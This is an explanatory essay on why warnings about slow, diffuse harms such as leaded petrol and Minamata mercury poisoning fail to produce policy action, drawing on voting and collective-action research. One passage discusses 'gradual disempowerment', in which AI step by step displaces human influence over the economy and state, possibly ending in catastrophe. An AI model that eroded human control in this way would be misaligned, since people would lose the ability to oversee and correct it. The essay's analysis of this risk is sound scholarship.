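# Why warnings about slow, diffuse AI harms often fail to produce policy action

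## What counts as a slow, diffuse harm and as a failure to act

Some harms build up over years, are spread thinly across many people and do little damage to whoever causes them. Climate change is the best-known example, and antibiotic resistance is another. Scientists often publicly warn of such harms in advance, and governments often respond late, weakly or not at all. Two possible effects of artificial intelligence seem similar: the loss of jobs to machines, and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Political scientists, economists and historians have proposed many reasons why such warnings lead to so little action. The evidence for those reasons is uneven, and some of it doesn't rule out that officials were right to wait.

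Leaded petrol produced a sudden harm and a slow one at almost the same time. It went on sale in the United States in February 1923, containing tetraethyl lead to stop engines knocking. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) reports that over five days in October 1924, five of the 49 tetraethyl lead workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 more had severe palsies, tremors or hallucinations. Every major newspaper in New York covered the story. New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned the sale of leaded petrol, but New York City's ban lasted only a little over three years and the others were shorter.

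The lead from exhaust pipes did its harm gradually rather than in a single week. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, and no binding federal rule yet limited these emissions.

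### Three properties that come apart

A slow-onset harm accumulates over years, with no single event marking its start. A diffuse harm is spread across so many people that each bears too little of it to have much reason to organise against it. An externally borne harm, which economists call a negative externality, falls mainly on people other than those who cause it and profit from the activity. Lead from car exhaust had all three properties. Drivers breathed it too, but each bore only a tiny part of the harm from their own car.

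A harm can have one of these properties without the others. A severe solar storm would knock out power grids in an afternoon and hurt millions of people, but nobody would have caused it. *Lead Poisoning* (Lewis, 1985), a history for the journal of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes how Roman aristocrats slowly poisoned themselves with food and wine they liked to season with lead, so they bore the harm they caused. The refinery deaths of 1924 fell on employees and not on the companies, but they were neither slow nor diffuse.

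Keeping these properties separate helps explain why governments fail to act. At Minamata in Japan, the chemical company Chisso discharged methylmercury into one bay, and people who ate the fish became gravely ill. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956, yet the government did nothing to stop the discharge. It accepted the cause only in 1968, after Chisso had stopped using the process responsible. Diffuseness cannot explain the twelve-year delay, because the victims were neighbours with an identifiable disease and an identifiable polluter. The Minamata case history in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of such histories, attributes the delay to obstruction by Chisso and a government that ranked industrial growth above public health.

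A related term in crisis research is "creeping crisis", which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses for a crisis that both begins and ends slowly. Leaded petrol fits because lead levels in soil are still high, even though nearly all countries had phased it out by 2012. But the paper's definition also requires that the authorities have dealt with the threat insufficiently. Studying how often governments neglect slow harms requires a definition of slowness based on the harm alone, because this one excludes slow harms that governments handled well.

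### Where a warning can stall

Several steps come between a harm and its remedy. Someone detects the harm. Officials hear the warning, believe it, and assign an office to deal with the harm. The government then chooses a remedy and enforces it.

A harm can go undetected because nobody measures it. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water systems in New England installed over 700 miles of pipe with a plastic lining made with the solvent PCE, and nobody discovered until 1976 that the solvent was leaching into the drinking water. Even when some people know about a harm, others may not hear of it because those people keep quiet. For example, people with early evidence that vinyl chloride damaged workers' skin and bones did not share it with regulators or other workers. Both cases come from the European Environment Agency volume.

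People can disbelieve a warning in good faith. Medical experts at first missed the damage that methylmercury did to unborn children at Minamata because the medical consensus was that it could not cross the placenta. Sometimes the warning itself is so vague that an official could believe it and still have nothing to plan for. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) partly blames experts for the neglect of pandemic warnings, because they had predicted a pandemic for years without specifying how lethal or transmissible it would be, or roughly when to expect it.

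The letters that Rosner and Markowitz found show a failure to assign, in which government offices passed along the question of whether leaded gasoline was dangerous until it was left to the manufacturer. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to an Assistant Surgeon General, A. M. Stimson, that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Stimson thought the danger real enough to test and suggested that the Public Health Service's chemistry and pharmacology division do it. The division's director objected that the work might take a year, that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether there was a risk, and that industry could supply the data. When the Surgeon General then asked the chairman of DuPont about health effects, Thomas Midgley of General Motors answered that nobody had taken any experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of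 lead.

At the stage of choosing a remedy, a warning can fail because there is no solution. Boin and colleagues cite the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's phrase "no solution, no problem". That explanation does not fit leaded petrol well, because experts of the time knew of an alcohol additive that they judged equally effective and cleaner. Boin and colleagues also raise the possibility that a society recognises a threat but decides to live with it, because too many people depend on what produces it, such as cheap antibiotics or cars. To an outsider, that decision looks the same as a failure to notice the threat.

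Enforcement can fail after every other step has succeeded. American factories tightened their controls on the pesticide DBCP after 1977, when workers at one plant found they could not father children, but growers in Latin America, the Philippines and parts of Africa kept spraying it.

### Five grades of policy action

Governments rarely do literally nothing about a harm. Five grades describe their response more exactly, and the history of leaded petrol in the United States includes an example of each. The 1922 example comes from Rosner and Markowitz, and the rest come from Lewis.

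| Grade | What the government does | Leaded petrol in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the matter to those who cause the harm | 1922: the Public Health Service relies on industry for data |
| Inquiry or monitoring | Studies the harm or keeps count of it | 1925–26: a panel under the Surgeon General runs tests for seven months |
| Voluntary measure | Announces a limit that nobody has to obey | 1927: 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon |
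| Binding rule | Imposes a legal duty | December 1973: EPA orders a cut from about 2.0 to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon |
| Enforced rule | Makes the duty take effect | 1980: the 0.5 gram limit applies, after lawsuits had delayed the programme by two years |

Whether Henderson's warning of April 1925 failed depends on what counts as action. An inquiry began within a month, although the refinery deaths, not Henderson, had prompted it. A voluntary measure took two years, a binding rule more than 48, and an enforced one about 55. Someone who counts inquiries as action can call the warning a success, while someone who counts only enforced rules will call it one of the worst failures on record.

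The voluntary standard is an especially doubtful sign of success. The 1927 limit equalled the most that any refiner was then using and so, as Lewis puts it, "imposed no real restraint". In 1958 the Surgeon General loosened it to about 4.23 grams of lead per gallon, when refiners used about 2.4 on average. By contrast, EPA estimated that the amount of lead in the air fell by 64 per cent between 1975 and 1982, after binding limits and cars that needed unleaded petrol had arrived.

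Governments also move down the scale. In May 1925 the Surgeon General suspended all production and sale of leaded petrol. The panel reported in June 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban if "proper regulations" controlled the fuel's distribution and use. Sales resumed, and compulsory standards did not follow until the 1970s. A study that records only the highest grade a government reached would miss this reversal.

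### The two AI harms

Labour displacement means the loss of jobs, hours or entry-level openings because machines do the work. It seems slow because an employer can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone or making news. It seems externally borne because the employer keeps the saving while workers take the loss. The early figures might even be reassuring. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. There are considerable doubts, though, about whether labour displacement counts as a slow, diffuse harm. Workers know when they lose a job, unlike a child who doesn't know there is lead in its blood, and members of a threatened occupation can organise. The harm is not diffuse if the losses fall heavily on a few occupations, or slow if they come in mass layoffs.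 Many economists would also object to the word "externality" here. They call a loss that reaches a worker through falling demand for her labour a pecuniary externality, which standard theory does not treat as a market failure in itself because other people gain what she loses.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. Each firm or ministry that hands over a task gains by doing so, while the loss of influence is spread across everyone. This resembles exhaust fumes more closely than job losses do, because those who hand over the tasks eventually lose influence too, just as drivers also breathe the fumes. Whether the harm stays slow is disputed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)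 describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, so at least the end would be sudden. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. Unlike lead in the blood, this loss of influence has not yet been measured.

### Cases that researchers pick because they ended badly

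People still quote Henderson because he was right. If lead in exhaust had proved harmless, no casebook would mention the officials who ignored him. Geddes describes this general problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Political scientists call it selection on the dependent variable, and it arises when a researcher who wants to explain an outcome studies only cases in which it occurred. Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known and highly regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions from the original in all three.

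The *Late lessons* volumes are open to the same objection. The European Environment Agency chose its topics on the advice of its editors, an advisory board and scientific committees, and it commissioned authors who had already worked extensively on each subject. Most of the cases are what it calls "false negatives", early warnings that led to no preventive action. Collections like this are good for studying how warnings stall, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

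Some invented numbers make the gap plain. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings, of which 40 are true, and governments ignore 10 of the true ones and 144 of the false ones. Officials then miss a quarter of the real harms, and when they ignore a warning they are right 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose experts issue only 17 warnings, of which 12 are true, and governments ignore 10 of the true ones and 3 of the false. Officials miss five real harms in six, and ignoring a warning is right less than a quarter of the time. A historian of ignored warnings would find the same ten sad stories in both worlds. (Even in the first world waiting might be bad policy, if ten harms on the scale of leaded petrol cost more than 144 needless rules.)

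The Agency tried to fix this. The 2001 volume had no false alarms, and the 2013 volume has a chapter in which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner confirm four out of 88 alleged ones. But they counted only alarms that had led to regulation. A false warning that officials sensibly ignored is therefore missing from both the false alarms and the tragedies, and we would need such cases to know how often ignoring a warning was right.

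Choosing cases because the response was slow also makes it harder to identify what caused the delay. The European Environment Agency attributes delay to the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated information, strong opposition from corporations and the scientific establishment, and official habits that favour the short term. Testing this explanation requires checking whether the same factors were present when the response was quick. Some were present in the case of vinyl chloride. There was early secrecy, and estimates of the cost of tighter controls were greatly exaggerated, yet the industry responded very promptly once the evidence of liver cancer in workers was public. This single case shows only that opposition and secrecy do not always produce decades of delay.

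Correcting for selection is difficult. Much of the dispute in *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, concerns how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. The grades of action raise the same difficulty, because if the 1925 panel counts as policy action, leaded petrol no longer belongs on the list of ignored warnings.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for efforts to head off a severe problem a decade or more in advance, and included predictions that failed, such as *The Population Bomb*. None of its 20 leads was clearly as far-sighted as its benchmark, the actions of the physicist Leó Szilárd. This is weak evidence, since the leads came from web searches, friends and a bounty, and one researcher rated each after about half an hour. The criteria also suit slow harms badly. Clair Patterson, who fought leaded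 petrol, scored 3.74 out of 10 because the harm was already under way when he acted, but that is when most of the evidence of a slow harm arrives.

Even where the harm was real, officials may have had reason to wait. Lewis insists that there was no proof of damage from low-level lead exposure until shortly before he wrote. The European Environment Agency holds that, across its historical health cases as a group, there was more than enough evidence for much earlier action. Both can be right about leaded petrol, because Lewis means proof that the fuel did harm and the agency means grounds for taking precautions. The 1926 panel complained that seven months was too short for symptoms of lead poisoning to appear, and asked the government not to let the investigation lapse. But almost no independent research followed for several decades, and most of the information came from industry and the scientists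 it paid. Given what was known in 1926, a ban was debatable, but dropping the research is much harder to defend, because it left officials in the 1950s knowing little more than those in the 1920s.

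## Theory: why officials may delay even when they believe the warning

In 1922 Assistant Surgeon General Stimson thought lead from exhaust pipes was dangerous enough to test, but his service left the question to the companies that would sell the fuel. Disbelief cannot explain that kind of delay. Political scientists and economists have proposed that it can arise from the way officials and voters respond to the incentives they face and the news they see, without ignorance or bribery. An official may also be right to delay.

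### Who has a reason to organise

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including those who gave the campaign nothing. Each person does best by letting others contribute, and if most people reason this way, there is no campaign. Small groups have less of this problem, because a member who gets a large share of the benefit may find it worth contributing even if nobody else does.

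Suppose a pollutant costs ten million people 20 dollars each, and preventing it would cost five firms 20 million dollars each. Prevention would save 200 million dollars for 100 million, but each firm has a million times as much at stake as each person. Someone who spends a dollar's worth of time on a letter to a legislator would have to raise the chance of a rule by five percentage points to break even, and no single letter does that. A firm that spends a million dollars on lobbying has to lower the chance by the same five points, which a million dollars might well achieve. The firms have a free-rider problem too, since each would like the other four to pay for the lobbyists, but five firms can easily coordinate and see who hasn't paid.

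Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that the successful ones offer members something outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance, or compel people to join, as some trade unions did. This helps a threatened occupation that already has a union, but does little for people connected only by the air they breathe.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and their benefits are each concentrated on a few or spread across many.

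| | Costs concentrated | Costs diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits concentrated** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Client politics: a small group wins a favour that everyone pays for, such as a subsidy |
| **Benefits diffuse** | Entrepreneurial politics: a few firms resist a rule that helps everyone a little, such as a pollution limit | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most people gain, as with state pensions |

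Preventing a diffuse harm usually belongs in the bottom left cell. By Olson's logic alone, laws against such harms should hardly ever pass, yet the United States passed many in the 1960s and 1970s, on car safety, clean air and clean water. Wilson credited "entrepreneurs", such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who organise on behalf of a public that would never organise itself, often with the help of a scandal or a disaster. On Wilson's account, such laws are possible, but they are difficult to pass and come at irregular times. They are harder to pass when the harm is slow, because entrepreneurs then have few scandals to use.

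An issue can also move from one cell to another. If the five firms could pass their whole cost on to customers, the ten million people would each pay 10 dollars to avoid losing 20. The firms would then have much less reason to resist, and the question would become whether most people think the price is worth paying.

### Costs before the election, benefits after it

Elections can also give officials a reason to delay measures whose costs come before their benefits. For example, a measure might cost 100 in its first year and prevent losses of 30 a year from the sixth year on. By the end of the tenth year, it would have prevented losses of 150, but voters in a fourth-year election would have seen only the cost.

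Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward a president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. They drew several possible reasons from earlier research. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness mostly buys public goods. Preparedness is hard to see and makes dull news, and nobody can observe how bad the disaster would have been without it. Its benefits may also arrive after the official who paid for it has left office, and voters may care little about the distant future.

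These reasons call for different remedies. A longer term of office would help if credit arrives too late, but not if people can't see the disaster that was prevented. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the ozone treaty as an example, because people do not credit it for the skin cancers they never got. The person who gives a warning also receives less credit afterwards when more people believed it beforehand.

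### Rational voters who still fail to reward prevention

It is tempting to blame all this on short-sighted voters. Several formal models produce too little prevention without them.

*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who wants to keep his job. The public cannot observe his ability or his actions, so it judges his ability by outcomes. If the crisis is rare enough, he neglects prevention and works on whatever improves ordinary times. A crisis that comes on average once in fifty years has only about an 8 per cent chance of arriving during a four-year term, so the public will probably judge him on ordinary business alone. The model fits pandemics better than leaded petrol, which did damage every day.

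Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, instead assume that politicians have private information about their own motives. In their model, voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for the public. Voters still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how distrust can stop honest politicians from acting on a real threat. Suppose 30 per cent of politicians are crooked and would build a flood wall whether or not the town needs one, because a friendly contractor gets the job. The other 70 per cent would build only when the wall is necessary, which is half the time, and voters can't judge the need. Out of 100 incumbents, 30 crooked ones and 35 honest ones build. A builder is therefore crooked with probability 46 per cent,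 compared with 30 per cent for an untried challenger, so voters who want an honest politician vote the builder out. Honest incumbents who care enough about their jobs expect this and stop building, which makes a new flood wall an even stronger sign that the politician is crooked.

Li and Zhou (2020), in *A Model of Crisis Management*, describe how a policy's success can discredit it. A government knows that a threat is severe. A citizen thinks it severe with probability *m* and does not trust the government enough to change her mind on its word. If the threat is severe, a heavy response prevents a bad outcome with probability *h*, and a light response does so with a lower probability, *l*. If the threat is mild, the bad outcome never occurs. The bad outcome lowers her welfare by 1, and a heavy response lowers it by *c* compared with a light one. She therefore favours the heavy response only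 if *m* is at least *c*/(*h* − *l*). But she judges the government afterwards, using what she has learned from the outcome. If the government responded heavily and all went well, her belief that the threat was severe drops to *mh*/(*mh* + 1 − *m*).

Let *c* be 0.25, *h* 0.8 and *l* 0.3, so that she needs to be at least 50 per cent sure. Suppose she starts at 55 per cent and favours the heavy response. If it works, her belief falls to 49 per cent and she decides that the government overreacted. She therefore approves of the heavy response only when it fails, which happens 20 per cent of the time. She approves of the light response whenever the country avoids the bad outcome, which happens 30 per cent of the time. A government that cares only about approval chooses the light response, and the chance of a bad outcome rises from 20 to 70 per cent.

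The result reverses if the citizen is worried enough at the start, or if a light response is so likely to fail that blame for doing too little becomes the bigger danger. It also rests on the strong assumptions that the citizen learns nothing from the government's choice of policy and that she judges the decision with hindsight. Li and Zhou report that their main result holds even if she does learn from the policy, except in an extreme case.

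Slow harms make the trap worse in two ways. First, the citizen in Li and Zhou's model sees the outcome before she passes judgement, but the damage from a slow harm may appear long after the official has retired, which removes most of the political risk of a light response. Second, a cautious government in the model can escape the trap by pointing to another country that responded lightly and suffered for it. If a harm grows at the same slow pace everywhere, no country can provide that comparison in time.

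Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the premise that voters don't value prevention. They find strong support for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them, even in the groups that favor them least. The support for the policies is consistent with Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters also want more prevention than they get, but the support for the candidates contradicts it unless respondents assumed the money would be well spent. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is explained. Voters who distrust politicians' motives may be unable to tell whether the spending is wasteful, so the advice assumes that part of the problem is already solved.

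### Attention that comes and goes

Officials and the public can attend to only a few problems at a time, and three accounts of delay start from that fact.

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy change as the meeting of three "streams". The Option Space, an online newsletter, summarises these as a problem that has become undeniable, a workable proposal from experts, and favourable politics. When all three coincide, a policy window opens briefly, and somebody has to push a proposal through it. Unlike the other two accounts, Kingdon's theory predicts that equally alarming events will lead to different results depending on what people had prepared beforehand. If that is right, warnings that go ignored for years may still be useful if someone drafts a law in the meantime.

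Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of crisis mostly follows a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, and has little to do with changes in real conditions. In this "issue-attention cycle", a problem exists before the public notices it. People then become alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, realise what a solution would cost, gradually lose interest, and finally give the problem only occasional attention for a long period. Downs's distinctive prediction is that interest will fall once people see the cost, even if the harm is as bad as ever. Campaigners who win public attention therefore need to secure a binding commitment before the cost becomes clear.

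Boin and colleagues separate the growth of a threat from the growth of attention to it. Everybody recognizes the danger of an explosion or an earthquake at once, but people may take years to agree that a slow trend is dangerous. Meanwhile, the trend produces scattered incidents that each look manageable. They argue that dealing well with a symptom can make attention fade and let the underlying threat grow unobserved. For example, a hospital that contains an outbreak of a resistant infection also removes the most pressing reason to examine how doctors prescribe antibiotics. Neither Kingdon's account nor Downs's implies that handling incidents well locally will delay action on their cause.

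In one case described by Boin and colleagues, experts warned for years about organised crime in the Netherlands, but politicians did not make it a priority until September 2019, when a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer representing a witness against a gang leader. The next day, politicians called for a concerted effort. All three accounts are consistent with events up to the murder, but they differ on what happens next and on what would explain it if the effort faded. On Kingdon's account, the explanation would be that no workable plan existed at the time. On Downs's, it would be that the public lost interest after learning what the plan would cost. On the creeping-crisis account, it would be that an arrest or a security measure dealt with the immediate danger and left the drug trade alone.

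### When waiting is the right decision

Delay can be reasonable, because a warning may be wrong and action costs money either way. Suppose action costs 40 and completely prevents a harm that is real with probability 0.3. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the harm is real and pay the 40 only if it is.

| | If the harm is real (0.3) | If it is not (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
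| Act now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, and lose nothing by it | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait, and lock in harm worth 100 | 140 | 0 | 42 |

If nothing is lost in the meantime, waiting is far better, because a government that acts at once spends 40 on a problem that probably doesn't exist. If waiting locks in harm worth 100 that no later action can undo, acting now is slightly better. Irreversibility alone changes the answer, since the odds and the cost of action are the same in both cases.

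Waiting avoids a 70 per cent chance of spending 40 for nothing, an expected saving of 28, but it risks a 30 per cent chance of a locked-in harm of 100, an expected loss of 30. Acting now is therefore slightly better. At the same odds, waiting would be better if the locked-in harm were below about 93. With the harm at 100, waiting would be better if its probability were below about 29 per cent. Experts can rarely distinguish a probability of 28 per cent from one of 30 per cent, so two honest officials could read the same report and reach opposite decisions.

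It also matters whether the government can reverse its own action. If it could recover 30 of its 40 after learning that the harm was not real, the expected cost of acting now would be only 19. That would still be worse than waiting if waiting did no harm, but much better than waiting while harm accumulates. This is a reason to start with measures that cost little to undo.

Waiting also makes sense only if the government learns something in the meantime. If nobody collects evidence for a year, the government faces the same choice at the same odds, after another year of harm. Wiener (2016) argues that the best case for precaution against rare catastrophes is the inability to learn from experience, not uncertainty as such. He suggests that experts tend to worry about these risks more than the public does, the reverse of the pattern for dangers people have lived through. He also warns that careless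 precaution can set the wrong priorities or create new catastrophic risks. Slow harms differ from his cases because society can learn about them while they build up. But somebody has to pay for the measurements, and the results have to arrive while most of the harm can still be prevented.

An inquiry can therefore be a sensible response even though it ranks low among the grades of policy action. Suppose a study costing 5 would settle the question quickly, with only 10 worth of harm becoming permanent in the meantime. Studying first would have an expected cost of 20, half the 40 it would cost to act at once. The 20 consists of 5 for the study plus a 30 per cent chance of a further 50 (40 for acting and 10 for the permanent harm).

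All these figures are costs to society, but an official may be weighing something else. If the 40 falls before the next election and the 100 falls after it, an official who cares only about the election sees a cost of 40 for acting and none for waiting, and so will wait in every row of the table.

### Explanations that fit either outcome

Several of these theories can explain almost any outcome once it is known. Olson's logic can explain why a government ignores a diffuse harm, and Wilson's entrepreneur can explain why it acts, since a historian who searches long enough can nearly always find a campaigner who fits the role. In both 1925 and 1973, a limit on leaded petrol stood to hurt a few companies and benefit the public, so the issue stayed in the same cell of Wilson's table. The table may help explain why a binding rule was so hard to get, but it can't explain the rule's timing, because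 who stood to gain and lose hadn't changed.

Kingdon's theory of policy windows has a similar weakness, because it can be made to fit events after the fact. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was followed by open letters, amendments to the EU's AI Act and new AI safety institutes, and The Option Space describes it as a policy window. Yet the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only non-binding declarations. One could say either that people used the window or that it never fully opened for a treaty. To test the theory, a researcher would have to record how ready the proposals and the politicians were before knowing what happened. Downs allows the stages of his cycle to vary in length from issue to issue, so the cycle fits a long silence before sudden interest as well as a short one. A creeping crisis is defined partly by a poor response, so the concept cannot explain why the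 response was poor.

The models of voters are more precise, but they depend on beliefs and motives that are hard to observe. Even voting data may not show which model is right. For example, voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) shows that fully rational voters could do this, because a disaster changes what they can learn about the person in office, though some researchers take it as evidence that voters are confused about blame.

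Officials who delay because the evidence may soon improve will say that more research is needed, and so will officials who delay because an election is near. Their later actions may show which reason they had, because an official who is waiting to learn has a reason to fund the research. Officials let research on leaded petrol lapse after 1926, so by this test they were not waiting to learn.

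## Statistics: votes, disaster spending and aid after job losses

Formal models can explain why an official who wants votes would neglect prevention, but they can't establish that prevention wins no votes. To check this in the United States, Healy and Malhotra combined records of where the federal government spent disaster money with county voting records for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

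### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Their data cover nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. They then added up what each county received in the three years before each election.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself from one election to the next, after removing the nationwide swing. Comparing counties that received a lot of disaster spending with counties that received little would be misleading, because places that flood often may also vote differently. The study also controlled for disaster damage and for the share of the vote the president's party had won in the county at the previous election.

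When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that followed the September 2001 attacks. This doesn't prove that votes drove the spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from criticism of failures to help victims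 after a California earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

Counties also received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra control for that earlier vote, but if officials also send money to places where they expect the party's support to grow anyway, the estimate overstates the effect of relief on votes.

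They tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. If voters give credit to the wrong president, then projects that start and finish within one term should earn more votes than projects in general, but they didn't. If voters remember only the last year, spending in that year should matter more, but its effect was about the same. The paper therefore calls voters "myopic" but doesn't find that they have short memories. The effect did depend on whether the money went to individuals. The table converts the paper's estimates into the change in vote share when spending rises from 1 to 10 dollars per person.

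| Spending | Change in vote share, in percentage points | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | 0.46 to 1.32 |
| Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.45 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | −1.94 to 1.50 |
| Preparedness for shared purposes, such as flood control | −0.17 | −0.46 to 0.12 |

These figures are better evidence that voters reward payments to individuals than that they reward relief over prevention, which is the paper's headline claim. Clearing debris after a storm won the president's party no more votes than flood control before it. Voters might also reward a cheque for preparedness as much as a cheque for relief, but only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the estimate of that effect is very imprecise. The distinction makes little practical difference for most diffuse harms,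 because preventing them provides shared benefits, such as clean air, that a government can't deliver to households individually.

### How one dollar becomes fifteen

Low spending on disaster preparedness is a failure only if preparedness works. Healy and Malhotra tested whether it does by estimating how disaster damage in a county changed after the county had received more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles. They had to control for earlier damage because counties often get this money after an unusually bad disaster, and their damage would probably fall over the next few years anyway.

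They found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending reduced later damage by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged 47.0 billion dollars per election cycle, so the saving was 49.4 million dollars. The extra spending was 6.7 million dollars, so each dollar spent averted 7.37 dollars of damage within a single cycle.

A levee lasts longer than one election cycle, so the estimate also includes savings from later cycles. Assuming that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its effect each year and that a future dollar is worth 4 per cent less for each year of delay, each cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before. The savings are roughly 5.00 dollars in the first cycle, 3.40 in the second, 2.30 in the third and so on, for a total of about 15 dollars.

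The figure of 15 dollars is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because the paper's margin of error extends from about 3 dollars to about 27. Even 3 dollars would be a good return, so the conclusion that the government spent too little doesn't depend on the exact number. A more serious problem, which Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, is that 15 is an average over past projects. If officials built the most urgent levees first, the next one will avert less damage per dollar. On the other hand, the damage figures cover only property and crops, so they leave out any lives that preparedness saved.

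### Whether voters can see prevention

Gilens and colleagues object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and not what voters wanted, and that a voter can't reward the president for a levee she has never heard of. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent would do the reverse. The survey may overstate support for prevention, because it described prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which could lead people to assume that the project will work.

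Ballot measures are better evidence because voters are making a real decision about a named project. Gilens and colleagues find that measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. In 2006, for example, 64 per cent of California voters approved 4.1 billion dollars of borrowing for flood control. Healy and Malhotra attribute that vote largely to Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before.

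Healy and Malhotra tested whether visibility matters by comparing large projects, which they reasoned voters would be more likely to notice, with small ones. They found that large projects earned no more votes. But a large project can still be obscure, and they had no data on news coverage. The results of one FEMA programme, Project Impact, hint that visibility may matter. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of 500,000 or 1 million dollars and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, when a Democrat was president, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 per cent more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

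Legislators may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a survey experiment on the American public and state legislators. They told members of the public how much their own state and the average state spent on preparedness and relief, and how much damage past disasters had done. According to a summary by Gilens and colleagues, people on average wanted about six times as much spending on each. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. Legislators also reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

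*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, advises legislators that acting on this support would improve their chances of re-election. The study doesn't establish that, because it measured what people want, not how they vote. Bechtel and Mannino's survey experiment, in which people divided a disaster budget, also found considerable support for preparedness. Even if legislators are wrong about what their constituents want, they could be right that preparedness wins no votes, if few constituents find out who paid for it. That would reconcile the surveys with the county returns. If so, a legislator who wants credit for prevention has to publicise it.

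### The slow loss of factory jobs

Floods and hurricanes arrive suddenly, but the United States lost factory jobs to Chinese imports more gradually. Imports from China grew from 26 billion dollars in 1991 to 330 billion in 2007, adjusted for inflation. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes how the upheaval reshaped manufacturing communities over the following two decades.

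Factories were also closing because of automation and recessions, so the national total can't show how many jobs were lost to imports. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) therefore compared 722 local labour markets, which are groups of counties within which people commute to work. A place that made furniture or toys in 1990 faced far more Chinese competition than a place that made goods China hardly exported.

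They measured a local market's exposure by dividing the growth in each industry's Chinese imports among places according to their share of that industry's workers. Suppose furniture imports from China rise by a billion dollars and a town employs 5 per cent of the country's furniture workers. The town is assigned 50 million dollars of those imports, or 1,000 dollars per worker if 50,000 people work there.

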